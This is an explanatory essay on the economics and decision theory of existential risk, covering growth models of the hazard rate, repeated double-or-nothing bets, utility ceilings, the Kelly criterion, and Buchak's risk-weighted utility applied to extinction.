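Growiec and Prettner's findings on safety spending depend less on this scale. A planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is consistent with accepting a 45% chance to get the AI, because at 30% growth consumption rises about eightfold every seven years, so giving up seven eighths of it is about as bad as a seven-year delay. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the planner would still give up about 80%. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI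 safety.

### Why the hazard might rise and then fall

In these models, the planner can avoid the danger by refusing the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start instead from a world where people already have dangerous technologies and steadily invent more. They show that a planner's choices can make the hazard rate rise and then fall. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the theory that pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

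Let A be the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume. The planner lets people consume a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning dangerous kinds of production. Consumption is C = xA, and the hazard rate is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same, and α measures how much. The effectiveness of giving up consumption depends on β.

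Let V be the discounted value of civilisation's future. Raising consumption by 1% raises the hazard rate by about β%. At the best choice of x, the benefit of the extra consumption equals the expected loss:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V

Early on, people are poor and the future is worth relatively little, so the left side is larger even when x is 1. The planner gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner begins to cut x. From then on, the hazard rate is

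δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × V)

How the hazard rate changes over time depends on gamma. If gamma is above 1, the numerator, C^(1−γ), shrinks as consumption grows, while V approaches a maximum. The hazard rate then falls exponentially, its sum over all time is finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving forever. If gamma is exactly 1, the numerator stays constant while V grows linearly. The hazard rate then falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the sum to be finite, as in the earlier table of risks that shrink over time. If gamma is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero.

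Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case where γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2, and both the growth rate of technology and the discount rate are 2%. They choose the other values so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today. The hazard rate rises for about another 25 years, to just under 0.2%, and then declines, eventually by about 0.4% a year. The chance of surviving forever is about 65%. Consumption keeps growing, but as a share of potential consumption it eventually halves about every 58 years, and in the long run almost all of the economy's capacity goes to safety.

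If the planner never gave up anything for safety, the hazard rate would keep rising by 2% a year, and the chance of extinction within about 130 years would be 50%. In this model, acting rationally lowers the risk a great deal but does not minimise it. The planner accepts a 35% chance of extinction because safety means consuming less today, while a planner who cared only about survival would start making sacrifices immediately.

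### What survival depends on

In this model, humanity may survive forever under a rational planner with a gamma above 1, so Goetz's conclusion does not follow from rational risk-taking alone. But if gamma is 1 or less, extinction is certain, even though one rational planner controls the whole world. With a gamma of 0.5 and the other values from the simulation, the hazard rate would settle at 0.5% a year, and humanity would then last about 200 years on average. If technology had stopped advancing in 1949, the first year of the simulation, humanity would have lasted about 4,000 years on average.

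Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their value of 1.5 from the middle of the range used in macroeconomics. The estimates come from how people save, work and invest, and it is unclear how well they apply to extinction. Growiec and Prettner, who rely on similar estimates, call this use of them "uncharted territory". Whether humanity can survive forever also depends on how utility changes at consumption levels far above any people have experienced.

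Another condition is that β is greater than α. This means that if people kept their consumption constant and spent all the gains from new technology on safety, the hazard rate would fall. Otherwise, avoiding extinction would require consumption to fall to zero, which would also destroy civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than 1, so that the first sacrifices for safety do more good than later ones.

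Some evidence suggests that the first sacrifices are very effective. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. That would remove about 5% of the risk for less than 0.1% of world consumption, which implies that β is currently above 86. But they did not estimate α (the extra danger from future technologies) or how well safety spending would work once the cheap options had run out.

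According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model, which made consumption the source of the danger when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version includes technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this meets the objection. It does so only in part, because people in the model can still reduce the danger as much as they like by giving up consumption. That is plausible for a factory that might leak a virus, but less plausible for a published recipe for making the virus, which would remain available however much consumption people gave up.

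Technology must also keep improving. If it stopped, the hazard rate would stay constant and extinction would be certain. Slow growth may not be enough. With the values in the simulation, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time, which exponential growth eventually does. Faster growth helps a little, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. A sudden ten-year leap forward today would raise the chance of surviving forever by about 0.7 percentage points.

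### When policy fails

Everything so far assumes that someone chooses the best policy for the whole world. In comments quoted in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman criticised the 2020 version for treating policy on existential risk as a single collective decision that maximises utility.

If ten equal countries each set their own policy, each would pay the full cost of its safety measures but count only a tenth of the benefit. With the values in the simulation, they would start making sacrifices for safety about 80 years later than a single planner, after the hazard rate had risen to nearly 1% a year. The chance of surviving forever would be roughly 10%, compared with 65% under a single planner. It would stay above zero because even selfish countries would eventually be rich enough to give up a great deal for safety.

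The outcome is worse if policy does not respond to danger at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows, so that the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and extinction is certain.

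Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology makes humanity safer only if policy fails badly and for a long time. They acknowledge that this may happen, and cite Shulman and Thornley's view that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They do not oppose regulating dangerous technologies, because in their model growth reduces risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

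### Whether it is safe to stop

Jones's planner avoids further danger by stopping the development of new technologies, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, stopping makes extinction certain. The results differ because Jones models transition risk, which comes from developing new technologies, as with the Trinity test. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model describes state risk, which comes from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals, and continues after development stops.

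It is less clear whether faster growth increases transition risk. If doubling the speed of development doubles the hazard rate, the total risk stays the same, because people face twice the danger for half as long. If the hazard rate more than doubles, going slower is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good safety policy can make faster growth safer even in some of those cases, but this depends on whether one safety measure can cover many experiments. For example, testing sewage for new diseases can protect against accidents at any number of laboratories, whereas protective equipment has to be bought separately for each one.

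In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, they add that there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to grow if running experiments faster raises the hazard rate more than proportionally, but that the safest rate remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

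## Repeated double-or-nothing bets and what counts as utility

Most planners in the growth models eventually stop gambling, because further consumption adds less and less utility. In a comment on his own essay, Goetz described a card game that removes this reason to stop, because its rewards are in utility itself. An all-powerful being, Omega, offers a player an endless deck. Half the cards carry a star, a tenth carry a skull, and the rest are blank. Each star drawn doubles the player's utility for the rest of their life, and a skull kills them.

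### Why the player never stops

If death counts as zero, each draw multiplies expected utility by

0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4

and multiplies the chance of being alive by 0.9.

| Draws | Expected utility (today = 1) | Chance of being alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 90% |
| 10 | 29 | 35% |
| 50 | 20 million | 0.5% |
| 100 | 410 trillion | 0.003% |

The blank cards change nothing, so the game is equivalent to Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, where surviving a round doubles the player's utility. Doubling justifies any risk below 50%, and the risk here is one in six. The odds and the proportional gain never change, so a player who maximises expected utility keeps drawing until the skull comes, which on average happens on the tenth card.

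The player has no best plan. Stopping after 51 draws is better than stopping after 50, and the same holds for every other number, but never stopping means certain death, which is worse than not playing. The player could promise to stop after 50 draws, but the case for one more would then be exactly as good as it was for the first. Goetz suspected that maximising expected utility might therefore be the wrong rule.

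Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, shows why it is inconsistent to accept each bet but reject the whole series. Suppose someone prefers a coin flip to save five people over saving one for certain, and a coin flip to save 15 over saving five for certain. Two flips in a row give a 25% chance of saving 15, so this person should prefer that to saving one for certain. Someone who rejects the second flip in advance, but wants it after winning the first, will pay to give it up and then pay again to get it back.

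### Bets on lifespans and on the Earth

In similar puzzles, the prizes are things other than utility. Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* begins with a person who has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, this person can lower the 80% to 79.99992% and raise the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years. Each further trade is free, cuts the chance of survival by another millionth of its value, and makes the new lifespan ten to the power of the old one.

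Ordinary diminishing returns give the person no reason to refuse the trades. Even if utility rises only with the logarithm of lifespan, the first trade raises utility from ten billion to a number with ten billion digits. After about 2.3 billion trades, the chance of surviving the hour is one in 10^1000. The person then pays another penny to return to the original gamble, and has lost two cents for nothing. Yudkowsky admits that the dilemma confuses him. He credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who meant it as an objection to utility without an upper limit.

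*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives an example with smaller numbers. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

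In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a US jury later convicted of fraud. After Bankman-Fried said that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, Cowen offered him a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

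Bankman-Fried had two reservations. A second Earth might not double the value if humanity would eventually have settled it anyway, and it is hard to know that such an offer is genuine. Setting these aside, he did not object when Cowen concluded that he would keep playing. When Cowen asked whether this would gamble humanity out of existence, Bankman-Fried answered "not necessarily", since it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

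Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. A risk-neutral player would therefore accept ten rounds, which raise the expected number by 22% but leave only about one chance in 840 that anything survives. The Earth bet is a much worse deal than the card game, where ten draws multiply expected utility by 29 and leave the player with a 35% chance of being alive.

### What Omega doubles

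One commenter on Goetz's essay argued that the card game is trivial if Omega doubles vNM utility, because the player's own choices between gambles define that scale. If death has zero utility, an outcome has twice the utility of the present only if the player would accept a 50% risk of death to get it. Omega is offering such an outcome for a one-in-six risk of death, so anyone with consistent preferences must accept.

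If a player would still refuse, either no prize is worth that much to them, so Omega cannot make the offer, or their preferences violate the axioms, so they have no vNM utility to double. Neither case reveals a flaw in expected utility theory. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the theory in general. The theory requires an agent's choices to be consistent, but the agent has to decide what is worth risking.

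The game becomes informative if Omega doubles some other quantity V, such as happiness or how good the player considers the course of the world to be. As with the number of lives saved, a rational agent's utility need not rise in proportion to V. In the commenter's example, utility is the logarithm of V + 1. If V starts at 1 and death sets it to 0, an agent with this function playing with Goetz's deck will stop after five stars, when V is 32. If V starts at 1,000, the agent will not draw at all.

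Cowen's bet is the informative kind. A person can think that two Earths are exactly twice as good as one and still refuse to risk the only Earth at 51–49 odds. Bankman-Fried's answer depends on a premise that the axioms do not include, that one should be risk-neutral about value.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the card game can still test expected utility theory. He compared an expected-utility maximiser to a tool with two settings, a set of probabilities and a function that scores outcomes. The tool draws the card whatever the settings. If its owner decides after careful thought that drawing is wrong, no settings make the tool match the owner's preferences. The test is useful because people often do not know what they prefer until they have thought about such cases.

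This is a fair account of how someone might come to reject expected utility theory. But the theory recommends drawing under every utility function only if every utility function leaves room for another doubling. If a person's utility function has an upper limit, Omega eventually can't offer anything good enough to double their utility. Someone who is sure that drawing forever is wrong can therefore give up the theory, or keep it and conclude that their own utility has an upper limit.

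### What a ceiling does

Suppose that the highest possible utility is nine times today's. Three stars take the player from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8. A fourth star could only raise this to 9, so the expected utility of drawing again is

0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.7

which is less than 8, and the player stops. But the player has to draw three stars before the first skull, and the chance of that is (5/6)³, or 58%. The other 42% of the time, the player dies first. By the player's own standards this is an excellent bet, because a 58% chance of 8 is worth 4.6 times as much as not playing.

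The same calculation gives these results for other ceilings, and for Cowen's bet if utility is proportional to the number of Earths up to the ceiling.

| Ceiling (today = 1) | Stars before stopping | Chance of dying first | Chance of losing the Earth in Cowen's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 17% | 49% |
| 9 | 3 | 42% | 87% |
| 100 | 7 | 72% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 97% | 99.9997% |

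So a ceiling guarantees that the player will eventually want to stop, but a high ceiling does little to keep the player alive until then. The player will refuse the first card only if the ceiling is below 1.2 times today's utility, or below about 1.96 times in Cowen's bet. The growth-model planner with a gamma of 2, whose utility was 6 and could never exceed 7, would refuse both games.

Some people's preferences seem to be like this. One commenter on Goetz's essay could not think of any prize that would make a single draw worthwhile. Another was astonished and asked whether that person would really refuse even a small chance of saving every other living being at the cost of their own life. Many people might accept such a trade, which suggests that their utility can go far above today's level. But the trade depends on the others surviving, and losing a gamble on the Earth kills the people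 the player wanted to help.

### The costs of a ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who evaluates gambles must accept at least one of three awkward conclusions. A *reckless* person would give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A *timid* person will sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a prize if it very slightly lowers the chance of winning. Anyone who is neither must give up transitivity. In expected utility theory, being reckless means having utility with no upper limit, and being timid means having utility with one. Buchak's rule does not avoid this choice, because a large enough prize can still make up for the extra weight on losing.

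A reckless person will accept almost certain extinction for a tiny chance of a sufficiently good future. A ceiling on utility prevents this, but Beckstead and Thomas think it has serious problems of its own.

One of their examples starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid person might hold that no number of lives saved could justify lowering that chance to 9.9%. The first step changes the rescue so that, when it goes ahead, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. This is clearly better, since such a rescue will almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst one fewer. The next step raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 steps, the bad case saves nobody, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people. If each step was an improvement, this must be better than the original 10% chance, but the timid person denies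 that it is.

In another example, ten billion more years of happy life would bring a person very close to the ceiling on utility. A fair coin decides whether the person gets those years or an hour of misery. The person could raise the prize to 10^80 years by adding one second to the possible misery, but should refuse, because the extra years would add almost no utility and the extra second would subtract slightly more. The odds are one in two, so a general distrust of tiny probabilities cannot explain this caution.

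A ceiling on the value of the whole world can also make the better choice depend on distant events that the choice cannot affect. Suppose people on Earth can choose between a tiny chance of creating some happy lives and a trillion times greater chance of creating a trillion times as many. The second option seems obviously better. But a timid person may have to deny this if a remote galaxy might already be full of happy lives in just those cases where the second option would succeed.

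A ceiling on utility also doesn't rule out all bets on unlikely outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was equally good. Its people can either help everyone alive a little, or help only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. If the past was good, total utility is already near the ceiling, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. Someone whose utility has a ceiling may therefore choose the second option.

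Utility with no upper limit leads to other problems. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the gamble's expected utility, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it can produce, and a person who won any prize would want to hand it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any certain finite benefit. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he found the right framework unclear when infinities were involved.

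Beckstead and Thomas conclude that both timidity and recklessness are hard to defend. Their arguments make it difficult to adopt a ceiling merely to avoid Goetz's result, but they are less troubling for someone who, like the growth-model planner, has independent reasons to think further gains are worth little compared with what would be lost.

### Betting a fraction

Another commenter objected that Goetz's agents stake everything at once, when it is almost always possible to stake less. Gamblers and investors have a formula for this, the Kelly criterion. If a bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked and wins with probability p, they should stake the fraction

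f = p − (1 − p)/b

of their wealth. For a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, this is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%. The table shows what happens to bettors who take this bet 1,000 times.

| Stake each time | Median final wealth (start = 1) | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 400 million |

A bettor who stakes 10% of their money on each of 1,000 bets typically loses 95% of it, even though every bet is favourable. This happens because gains and losses multiply. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the starting amount, and a 51% chance of winning is not enough to make up for this. Staking everything each time gives by far the highest mean, but that mean comes entirely from the case in which all 1,000 bets win, which has a probability of less than one in 10^292.

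The blog post *on kelly and altruism* explains that, over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who starts with the same money, gets the same bets and regularly stakes a different fraction. But the Kelly bettor does not have the highest average wealth. Someone whose utility is proportional to money should stake everything every time, and will almost certainly end up with nothing. The Kelly stake maximises expected utility only if utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. The formula therefore cannot show that Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen was inconsistent, but it does show that he would be giving up the Kelly bettor's near-certainty of ending up richer.

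People often argue that those who gamble for charity should take more risk than this. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, quotes a conversation in which the interviewer Rob Wiblin says that it would be madness for an individual to bet $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, but not so crazy for an altruist. One person's donations are too small to run into steeply diminishing returns. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. *on kelly and altruism* accepts a version of this argument, but only while the donor provides a small share of the total pool of money. A donor who provides most of the pool should bet more cautiously. The Earth bet is the extreme case, because it stakes the entire pool.

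The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb goes further and identifies rationality with avoiding ruin. If 100 people each spend a day at a casino and one goes bankrupt, the other 99 can carry on. If one person goes for 100 days and goes bankrupt on day 28, that person cannot bet on the remaining days. Taleb argues that the average result across many gamblers is therefore a poor guide for one gambler who makes a long series of bets. Humanity is in the single gambler's position with extinction, because no other humanity would be left to carry on.

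By Taleb's definition, Goetz's agents are not rational. That partly changes the meaning of the word, because an agent who prefers the all-in bet, understands the odds and makes no mistakes is still choosing effective means to its ends. But the definition does identify the bad habit of judging each gamble as if it were the only one.

### When the stake cannot be divided

Players in Cowen's game can't bet just 2% of the Earth. The physicists at Los Alamos couldn't limit their risk to part of the atmosphere either, because ignition, if it had been possible, would have burned all of it.

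Playing Cowen's game less often is riskier than staking less on each round, because the chances of losing everything accumulate and a loss leaves nothing to rebuild from. Suppose humanity draws lots before each round and plays only 2% of the time. Each round then brings a 1.02% chance of a second Earth and a 0.98% chance of extinction. The expected gain is 0.04% a round, the same as for a Kelly bettor who stakes 2% of their money. After 100 rounds, the Kelly bettor has at least 13% of the original money, even if they lost every round, while humanity has a 63% chance of being extinct.

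Applying the Kelly criterion's logarithm directly does not help much. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any option with some chance of extinction has an expected value of minus infinity. Someone following this rule would refuse Cowen's bet if refusing carried no risk of extinction. In practice, every option carries some risk, so the rule ranks them all equally. One could break the tie by always choosing the option with the lowest risk, but that leads to the same problem as giving extinction infinite disvalue.

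The stake can be divided only if a disaster can be confined to part of humanity. With 100 self-sufficient settlements that could not harm one another, humanity could risk two of them at 51–49 and still have 98 if it lost. The advice to bet a fraction would then work as it does for money, but it does not apply to bets on the Earth until such settlements exist.

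## Risk aversion beyond expected utility

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows a player who cannot stake just part of the Earth to still be cautious, by giving extra weight to the chance of losing the planet. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) bases rational choice on the agent's utilities, probabilities and attitude to risk. Whether the extra weight leads an agent to avoid extinction depends on whether the agent thinks anything worse could happen.

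### How the weighting works

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has a higher expected utility (50 compared with 49), but it seems reasonable for her to prefer the certain 49, even without diminishing returns.

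Buchak's formula starts with the worst outcome, since the agent is certain to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ is the utility of the next worst, and p₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better. The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 100 birds is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25, so Sheila chooses the 49 birds.

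With r(p) = p², the worse half of the possibilities gets three times the weight of the better half. Mogensen (2024) writes in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks five times the weight is still reasonable but close to the limit.

Much of the support for such theories comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It involves four gambles on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

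| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, but C to D. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so under the independence axiom they should not affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Expected utility theory therefore can't produce both preferences, whatever utilities it assigns to money, but Buchak's formula can. If r(p) = p² and $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million, A is worth 0.990 and B is worth 1, while C is worth 0.020 and D is worth 0.012.

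### When extinction is the worst outcome

Suppose an agent can keep a certain utility of 100 or gamble on 200, with extinction, at 0, as the price of losing. An expected-utility maximiser accepts any risk of extinction below 50%. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth taking only if

(1 − p)² × 200 > 100

so the cutoff falls to about 29%. More generally, the cutoff is 1 − √(U0/U1).

| Utility if the gamble succeeds (now = 100) | Cutoff under expected utility | Cutoff when r(p) = p² |
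|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.99% | 0.50% |
| 200 | 50% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 68% |

With r(p) = p², the cutoff for small gains is about half what it is under expected utility. *How to value a person's life* explains that under expected utility, a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing one's life is 1/10,000 as bad as losing it. With r(p) = p², the risk is about 2/10,000 as bad, which is still very little.

Risk aversion of this kind therefore does little to answer Goetz. Halving the risk of each century's gamble would only double his 33 million years, and would add only a century or so if gambles kept becoming twice as frequent. A player with this risk function would also keep drawing Omega's cards, because a five-in-six chance of doubling their utility is worth (5/6)² × 2, or 1.39 times its current value.

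### When survival could be worse than extinction

Now suppose that humanity's survival leads to a future worth +100 with probability 0.7 and one worth −100 with probability 0.3, with extinction again at 0. The numbers come from an example by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, an article in the philosophy journal The Monist. The expected utility of survival is 70 − 30 = +40. With r(p) = p², its value is

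−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2

so the agent prefers extinction. Extinction is now the middle outcome, and the extra weight goes to the terrible future below it. An expected-utility maximiser would choose survival if the good future had a probability above 50%, but this agent requires about 71%.

Pettigrew uses the same pattern in an argument about charity to challenge longtermism, the view that our most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future for humanity. He measures utility in years of extraordinarily happy human life and considers four possible futures. In the long ones, humanity survives for a billion years with ten billion people alive at any time. The last column shows the weight each future gets if r(p) = p^1.5. This function represents moderate risk aversion, with which Sheila would regard an even chance of 100 birds as worth about 35 for certain.

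| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or raise it by the same amount by funding a charity that works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Either way, the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. Under expected utility, lowering the chance of extinction gains about a billion happy years. Under the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p^1.5, it loses about nine million, so the donor should hasten extinction. This is because the happy future, though 100 times as likely as the miserable one, gets only about a fifth as much weight.

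Pettigrew finds that this result holds for any initial probability of extinction, and for donations with larger or smaller effects. But at this level of risk aversion, it reverses if art, science and similar achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. It also depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If that future had a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, the ratio between them would be unchanged, but the donor would prefer extinction only if r(p) were p³ or steeper. That is more risk-averse than the attitude Buchak considers close to the limit of what is reasonable.

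### Whose attitude to risk counts

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a moral premise adapted from Buchak: when a choice might harm other people, the person choosing should use those people's attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the more cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor should choose as a risk-averse one would.

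He supports the premise with a story about eight hikers roped together. Their leader has to decide, without consulting them, whether to climb a stretch where one fall would badly injure everybody. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back, although all eight agree about the odds and about how good or bad each outcome would be. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. But he does not give the most cautious person a veto, because then one reasonable citizen who thought nuclear power stations too risky could stop a government from building them.

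Mogensen objects that this is not a good way to respect people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies a single risk function to the totals. One could instead apply each person's risk function to that person's own prospects and add up the results. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew's reply to Mogensen, gives an example in which two risk-averse people can have 2 units of welfare each for certain, or a gamble that gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. Both prefer the certain 2. But the gamble always produces a total of 5 instead of 4, so Pettigrew's method selects it whatever risk function it uses.

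Pettigrew accepts this. He replies that utilitarianism tells people what to aim for, but not which attitude to risk to adopt in pursuing it. They must therefore be able to justify the attitude to Asa and Bea, not the choice itself. Mogensen answers with a case in which total welfare is the same under both options, but both people prefer the same option. Someone who picked the other option could not defend it by pointing to greater total welfare. The method that adds up individual prospects gets this case right, but Mogensen argues that it fails when the choice affects who will exist. A person who will live only if humanity survives has no level of welfare if humanity dies out, so there is nothing to put into the formula. Entering zero would assume that people who never exist have a level of welfare, which Mogensen finds incredible.

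Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the hikers' case better. It also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how risk-averse the patient is.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add a problem about future people. Suppose a woman can have a child in her twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and who will grow up risk-averse. Or she can wait and have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life but will grow up risk-loving. The first child's attitude to risk favours waiting and the second child's favours the gamble, so whichever she chooses, she should have chosen the other. Pettigrew avoids the problem if every population that might exist would reject the risk, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that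 this condition holds.

These objections are strong enough to defeat the extension to everyone. They do not affect donors who are risk-averse themselves, because those donors do not need to adopt anyone else's attitude to risk.

### Whether risk aversion really favours extinction

Even a very risk-averse donor has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that the donor can work directly to prevent things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. For a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever the donor's attitude to risk. There is also no realistic way to end humanity peacefully, since a voluntary movement would need everyone to stop having children. Violent means, such as war, could leave survivors in a worse world and so make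 a miserable future more likely.

This is a convincing practical reply, but it doesn't change how the theory ranks survival and extinction. Another example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh makes that ranking look stranger. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, ours and a neighbour. With probability 0.7 every civilisation becomes a utopia worth +100, and with probability 0.3 every one becomes a dystopia worth −100. An agent with r(p) = p² would rather see a planet empty than run this gamble on it. Humanity can die out now, or it can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it reach the neighbouring planet and prevent a civilisation there, before dying out anyway. For this agent, dying out now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, so it turns down a chance to stop a gamble that it considers too risky for any planet.

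Pettigrew takes no position on what to conclude from his argument, and expects many readers to reject the longtermist's values or consequentialist ethics. One could also reject Buchak's theory. Much of its appeal is that it fits ordinary judgements like Sheila's, but few people who would choose the 49 birds would want to end humanity to avoid a one in 10 million chance of a miserable future. Expected utility leads to unwelcome conclusions too. With Pettigrew's utilities, it favours letting a million people die to raise the chance of the long happy future by one in ten billion.

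One could also keep Buchak's theory and change the risk function. Sheila's choice shows only how she treats a probability of 50%. With r(p) = (p + p²)/2, she would value the gamble at 37.5 birds, close to the 35 in Pettigrew's version. But the long happy future would then have a weight of about 1 in 200,000, over 30 times that of the miserable one, so the donor should prevent extinction. Pettigrew's result comes largely from a function that shrinks a chance of 1 in 100,000 by a factor of more than 300, which nothing in the birdwatching example supports.

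*Exceeding Expectations* gives another reason why attitudes to risk may sometimes matter less than they seem to. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Agents who follow Buchak's rule always choose a dominant option. Someone who cares about the total value in the universe is very unsure how much of it exists elsewhere. If this uncertainty is large enough, an option with higher expected value can become dominant, which could make survival the right choice in the 70–30 case. But dominance is harder to achieve when the higher expected value depends on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, as in Pettigrew's model.

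### Refusing at any odds

Some people seem to reject certain risks altogether. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) describes a 1998 survey of members of a research centre in quantitative economics. They were asked by email to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and to say whether they would swallow one for €152,450. Of the 64 who replied, 33 refused. If utility rises in proportion to money, each of those 33 valued their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output.

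When members of the centre answered the question again in 2009, 77 of 120 said no. Of the 57 people who answered both times, 15 had changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had become parents or had more children in the meantime. One person who switched to yes explained that they took much bigger risks in everyday life for smaller rewards.

Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, show that a sufficiently curved utility function can explain why someone would refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of death, even if they value their life at $7 million or less. But they report that some participants would have refused however small the risk was. An expected-utility maximiser cannot do this without violating the continuity axiom. Nor can someone who follows Buchak's rule, because r(1 − p) approaches 1 as the risk p shrinks.

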